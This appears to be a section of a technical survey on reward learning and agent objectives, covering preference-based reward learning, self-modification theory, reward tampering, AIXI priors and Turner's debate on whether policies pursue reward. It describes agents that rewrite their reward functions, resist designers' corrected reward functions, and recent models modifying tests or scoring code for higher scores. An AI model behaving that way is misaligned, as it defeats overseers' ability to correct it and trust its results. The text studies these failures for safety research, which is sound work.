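Marklund and Van Roy address this problem by learning the reward function and the person's value function together. They tested their method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and emerge on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both.

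The method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Larger values relative to the rewards slowed learning further. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the last state's value then cancels out. The simulated people chose by the same model the program assumed, so the test shows that the method can separate reward from value, but not that real people choose this way.

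If people judge clips by rewards alone, the method still works, because the program can set the person's value function to zero. But if people also consider what they expect to happen after the clip, the standard model does not work, because it cannot represent those expectations.

Recent papers handle the problem differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs instead of segments, which makes summed reward a more suitable score but obscures which steps deserve the credit. *SP3O* (2026) argues that people watching a segment can extrapolate beyond its end, and proposes a model between summed reward and regret (the negative of the summed advantages). *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) learns a value function directly from people's corrections of a robot. Some papers still use the standard approach.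 For example, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) assumes that preferences depend on summed reward over a run of fixed length.

### Evidence from trained agents

The clearest case in a trained agent comes from Atari experiments that Borja Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. An agent trained on a reward function learned from people climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues note that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that it included the value of getting closer to the key. The game also has both properties they identified, because completing the level ends the game and the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely. But this is an interpretation of one agent's behaviour, and they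 did not measure how much of the learned reward was value.

Their more practical examples are hypothetical. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose learned reward is high whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the system might get more reward by repeating these short exercises than by curing anyone. This depends on how soon another patient arrives, because with a long waiting list the system could more easily get the reward for a cure again. They also imagine a system whose users want it to shut down. If its learned reward is high for each step towards shutdown, it may keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

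Marklund and colleagues leave tests in real environments to future work, so their paper does not show that this failure occurs in deployed systems. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) still describes the confusion as a concern and uses Montezuma's Revenge as an example of a trained agent. A stronger test would use a simulator in which researchers know the true rewards and can calculate the values. They could collect real people's choices, learn a reward function from them and estimate β. They could then vary how easily the agent can return to the goal and check whether it starts waiting in valuable states when the theory predicts it will.

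## Whose reward and whose beliefs the expectation uses

A reward function learned from people's choices may contain mistakes, but the methods described so far keep it fixed while the agent acts. A capable agent might find a way to change it, for example by editing the program that computes its reward. The value of doing so depends on whether the agent judges the future by its present reward function or the new one. Expected return also depends on the agent's beliefs, because most agents don't know exactly how their environment works.

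### Three ways to value a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can choose a new utility function along with each ordinary action. A utility function scores what has happened so far, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the score is the latest reward. Suppose an action replaces the agent's present utility function u with u′, and its present policy π with π′. The paper defines three value functions:

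- Hedonistic: Q = E[ u′ + γ V^π ]
- Ignorant: Q = E[ u + γ V^π ]
- Realistic: Q = E[ u + γ V^π′ ]

In each line, V is the same kind of value function as Q. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present function and assumes it will keep following its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts how it will behave after the change.

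For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the agent's current reward function gives 1 per step for doing its task, for a total discounted reward of 10. The agent can also switch to a reward function that gives 10 per step whatever happens. After the switch, it has no reason to do the task, so suppose it stops. Switching then has a value of 100 under the new function and 0 under the current one.

| Value function | Value of keeping the task | Value of the change | Choice |
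|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps the task |

(Scores in the paper lie between 0 and 1. Dividing every number here by 10 would satisfy this and leave the choices the same.)

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility to 1 forever by typing a command instead of a move. A hedonistic agent types the command and then only needs to make sure that nobody reverses the change. According to the paper, an agent built to maximise the score it has at each moment, as in standard reinforcement learning, has an incentive to do this.

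The ignorant agent is less safe than its indifference suggests. If typing the command also earned an extra 0.01 under its current function, the agent would type it, expecting 10.01 and getting 0.01. It could damage its own program in the same way, because it assumes that its actions cannot affect its later choices.

The paper proves that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will be optimal by the original function in the situations it actually reaches. The agent can still accept useful changes, such as faster code. Bill Hibbard proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases its value. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result would also hold for an ignorant agent with the same rule. Their own theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

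The same reasoning makes a realistic agent resist correction. Suppose the designers discover that they specified the wrong task and offer a better reward function. If the agent accepted it, it would earn only 2 by its present function instead of 10, so it refuses. It may also turn itself into an agent that no longer explores or no longer learns what its designers want, if either activity lowers its expected score. Under the theorem, the agent therefore keeps acting on its first utility function, whether or not that function is a good one. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which a real system would have to learn.

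### Tampering with the reward process

The chess program could also leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win, which the 2016 theorem does not rule out. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) covers both cases. In its running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The agent could rewrite the program that computes the reward so that rocks count as diamonds, which the paper calls reward function tampering. It could also interfere with the information that program receives about what is in the goal area, which the paper calls input tampering. The paper excludes cases in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward but leaves the reward process untouched, such as the bicycle that circled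 its goal.

The researchers examine whether tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning something that the agent can cause and that raises the reward it observes. They draw a diagram with arrows from each decision to the events it can influence, and from those events to the rewards the agent maximises. If no path of arrows runs from a decision through the reward function to a reward, changing the function cannot be an instrumental goal. If there is such a path, changing the function may still not be an instrumental goal, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

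The remedy for reward function (RF) tampering is current-RF optimisation. The agent uses its present reward function to compare predicted futures, including those in which it has changed the function. The realistic agent judges the future this way, so it gains nothing by rewriting the program. A related remedy for input tampering is to compute the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. The agent then gains nothing by covering its camera with a picture of diamonds, as long as its model correctly represents them as only a picture.

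One objection is that people often need to update a reward function, especially one learned from their feedback. An agent that judges everything by its present function may try to prevent the update or influence the people giving feedback. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) proposed making agents indifferent to interruption instead. An indifferent agent has no reason to resist, but like the ignorant agent, it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidental damage.

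These guarantees cover only the objective the designer gives the agent. Everitt and colleagues state in the 2019 paper that they address only the problem of specifying that objective, known as outer alignment. If training produces a network that pursues some other goal, a proof about the intended objective does not apply to it.

### Expected reward in an unknown world

So far the agent has known the probabilities of its actions' results. When it doesn't, it has to average over the worlds it considers possible. In state B, the agent can try for 10 or settle for 7. If it believes that the exit either always works or never works, with equal probability, the first attempt still succeeds with probability 1/2, as in the original example. But always trying is now worth 10 in one world and 0 in the other, which averages 5, compared with 8.40 when each attempt had an independent 50% chance.

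The agent can do better by learning. If it tries the exit once and fails, it knows that the exit never works, so it should settle when it returns to B. This plan is worth 10 in the first world and 0.81 × 7 = 5.67 in the second, or 7.84 on average, compared with 7 for settling immediately. The expected return therefore includes the benefit of what the agent will learn, if its policy can depend on its whole history.

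AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, applies this idea to every environment that a computer program can describe. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write its predictions as a weighted average:

ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(observations and rewards | actions)

Here ν is one possible environment and w_ν is its prior weight, the agent's belief in that environment before seeing any evidence. A common choice is w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. As evidence arrives, AIXI raises the weights of environments that predicted it well. A policy's value is its average value across all the environments, using the current weights, and AIXI follows the policy with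 the highest average.

This definition doesn't need the Markov property, because AIXI's choices depend on its entire history. But no program can compute it. If one could, another program could simulate AIXI and create an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as AIXI does what the simulation predicts and 1 forever once it does anything else. AIXI's expected reward from following its own policy there would fall toward 0. Because its prior gives this environment some weight, deviating would eventually have a higher expected reward, which contradicts the assumption that its policy was optimal.

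### A prior that experience cannot correct

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For pure prediction the choice of machine matters little, since it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

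They construct a "dogmatic prior" from any policy that a program can compute. They add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. This environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the original mixture gets ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, both make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and the punishing environment keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) of the agent's belief.

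If possible values range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the agent expects deviating from the prescribed policy to yield at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. It therefore follows that policy whenever it expects more than 0.1 from it, even if another policy would earn nearly 1. A network trained on recordings has a similar problem with actions that the recordings don't contain, but its designer can collect more data. The dogmatic agent won't collect the data that would correct its beliefs, because it expects deviating to be ruinous.

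This proof uses a deliberately perverse machine. Nobody has shown that ordinary choices lead to such behaviour, or found a natural machine that would rule it out. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the chosen machine. The phrase "the highest expected reward in an unknown world" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the prior. Leike and Hutter also note that more exploration can reduce the problem.

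### Predictions that sum to less than one

AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can also add up to less than 1, because some programs in the mixture produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another. These programs stay in the mixture because no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If programs with a tenth of the total weight fail to produce a next observation, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to 0.9. A set of predictions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 in this way is called a semimeasure.

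The missing probability makes two definitions of value differ when they would normally agree. The iterative definition takes complete histories of m steps, multiplies the total reward in each history by that history's probability, and lets m grow without limit. The recursive definition follows the Bellman equation and multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it. If a history may break off, the iterative definition leaves out the rewards that came before the break.

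Leike and Hutter illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the recursive definition, the first action is better because its value before normalisation is 1, compared with 0.01 for the second. Under the iterative definition, the first action has a value of 0 because no history containing it lasts forever, so the agent chooses the second.

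The recursive definition is also easier to approximate. With it, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal policy for an infinite horizon, although nobody can tell when the guesses have become good enough. With the iterative definition, this is impossible for some choices of universal machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), therefore prefers the recursive definition. (It also swaps the letters V and W that the 2015 paper uses for the two, which is an easy way to misread either work.)

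### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no further observation can take no further action. They prove that, under the recursive definition, dying is equivalent to entering a state that the agent never leaves and in which every reward is 0.

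That zero affects behaviour, even though nobody chose it. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, for a value of 5 at γ = 0.9, and another action kills the agent. Death has a value of 0, so the agent stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the safe action gives −0.5 per step, for a value of −5, while death still has a value of 0, so the agent chooses death. The subtraction changes the agent's choice because the agent can end the task. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward normally makes no difference.

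Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safeguard by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it destroys itself if it becomes capable enough to do so. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous. The theorem doesn't restrict how the agent would destroy itself or what else it would damage.

They also prove that AIXI grows more confident of its survival even in a dangerous world. For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After it has survived 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous world falls to 11%, and after 50 steps to 0.5%. This happens even if the dangerous world is the real one, because only the agent's death would raise that belief, and the agent cannot observe its own death. The effect applies only to risks the agent has taken, so an agent that always avoids a cliff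 learns nothing about whether jumping would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question the link between missing probability and death. A program that stops making predictions has failed as a predictor, and they know of no strong argument that such failures tend to coincide with real danger. In their alternative reading, the agent doesn't know what happens in the missing cases. Its beliefs are then a set of probability distributions, each assigning the missing probability to possible continuations differently.

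A set of distributions gives a range of expected returns, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between actions. Wyeth and Hutter examine the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected return under any distribution in the set. If the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step. The Choquet integral then equals the recursive value, so an agent that assumes the worst about an unknown continuation makes the same choices as one that assumes death.

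The two readings give different values when 0 is not a possible reward. In the paper's "perilous" environment, rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. This raises the value of action 2 by 2/3 to 4/3, so the pessimistic agent prefers action 2, while the agent that treats the missing probability as death prefers action 1.

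Ignorance also removes the strange effect of subtracting a constant. In the example with the safe and the fatal action, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. The worst continuation is worth 0, and the safe action is worth 5. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these values to −10 and −5, so the safe action is still better by 5.

Wyeth and Hutter, who describe their analysis as exploratory, concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. An agent could instead rescale its predictions to add up to 1, which amounts to ignoring the programs that have stopped. For a designer worried about the agent's destruction, the clearest solution is to represent destruction as a state with a deliberately chosen reward, so that its value doesn't depend on a gap in the predictions.

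### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

All the agents in these theorems choose actions by calculating an expectation. Training with rewards need not produce such an agent, as Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it reliably preferred the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward.

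The REINFORCE update shows why this doesn't follow from training. The return multiplies the change in the policy's parameters, but the policy doesn't need the return as an input. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. These may include recognising pizza and moving towards it, without any representation of reward. If the designer stops training and switches off the reward, the policy behaves as before.

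Suppose a policy usually takes an action that gives a reward of 10 and has a one in a million chance of pressing a button that gives a reward of 100. It needs a million choices on average to press the button once, and until then the reward of 100 has no effect on its parameters. An agent that plans with an accurate model compares the two rewards and presses the button at the first opportunity. Turner's argument is strongest for cases like the first, in which training never rewards the agent for tampering because the agent never tries it.

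In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradients, which include REINFORCE and PPO. According to the discussion post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern replied to Turner that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise reward. Value iteration calculates expected reward from a model. AlphaGo searched through possible moves and used a value network to judge the resulting positions. Such systems choose actions by their expected reward, at least as far as their models and estimates are correct.

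Agents differ in how they respond when the reward changes after training. Suppose one action earns a reward of 10 and another 7, and the designer swaps the two rewards. A planner that receives the new reward function switches actions immediately. A Q-learning agent also chooses by an estimate of expected return, but its estimate comes from past rewards, so it switches only after it has experienced the new ones. A policy with fixed parameters never switches. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between agents whose training ends before deployment and those that, like people, keep learning from reward as they act.

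Another reply to Turner is that training favours policies with high reward, whatever computations they use. A policy that predicts how its work will be scored may do better across many tasks than one that learns a separate behaviour for each. This is more plausible for language models, because they have already learned from text what tests and scoring programs are. A model trained with PPO can write out a plan for raising its score, even though PPO itself does no planning, so we can't infer what a trained network computes from the name of its training algorithm. Demircan and colleagues found value-like features in Llama's activations, which shows that a language model can at least represent expected reward.

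Recent models do exploit their rewards. The policy that Li and colleagues trained on a frozen critic shortened its answers because the critic scored short ones higher. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and other recent models had sometimes modified tests or scoring code to get a higher score. The first result can be explained without a reward-seeking policy, since ordinary gradient updates would make short answers more common when they earned more reward. The second looks more like models pursuing a score, but similar tricks may have earned reward during training and become habits.

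To tell these explanations apart, researchers could keep a task the same and change only what they tell the model about its scoring. A policy that pursues the score should drop a trick once it learns that the trick no longer works and try new ones that training never rewarded, while a policy acting from habit should keep using the old trick. Turner's definition also requires the model to give up real success at the task for a higher score, so the test should include cases where the model can't succeed at the task and also get the higher score.

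The available protection against reward tampering depends on the type of agent. A designer can make a planner evaluate every predicted future with the present reward function. A policy trained with PPO has no separate component where the designer could make that change, so the designer has to keep tampering from earning reward during training.
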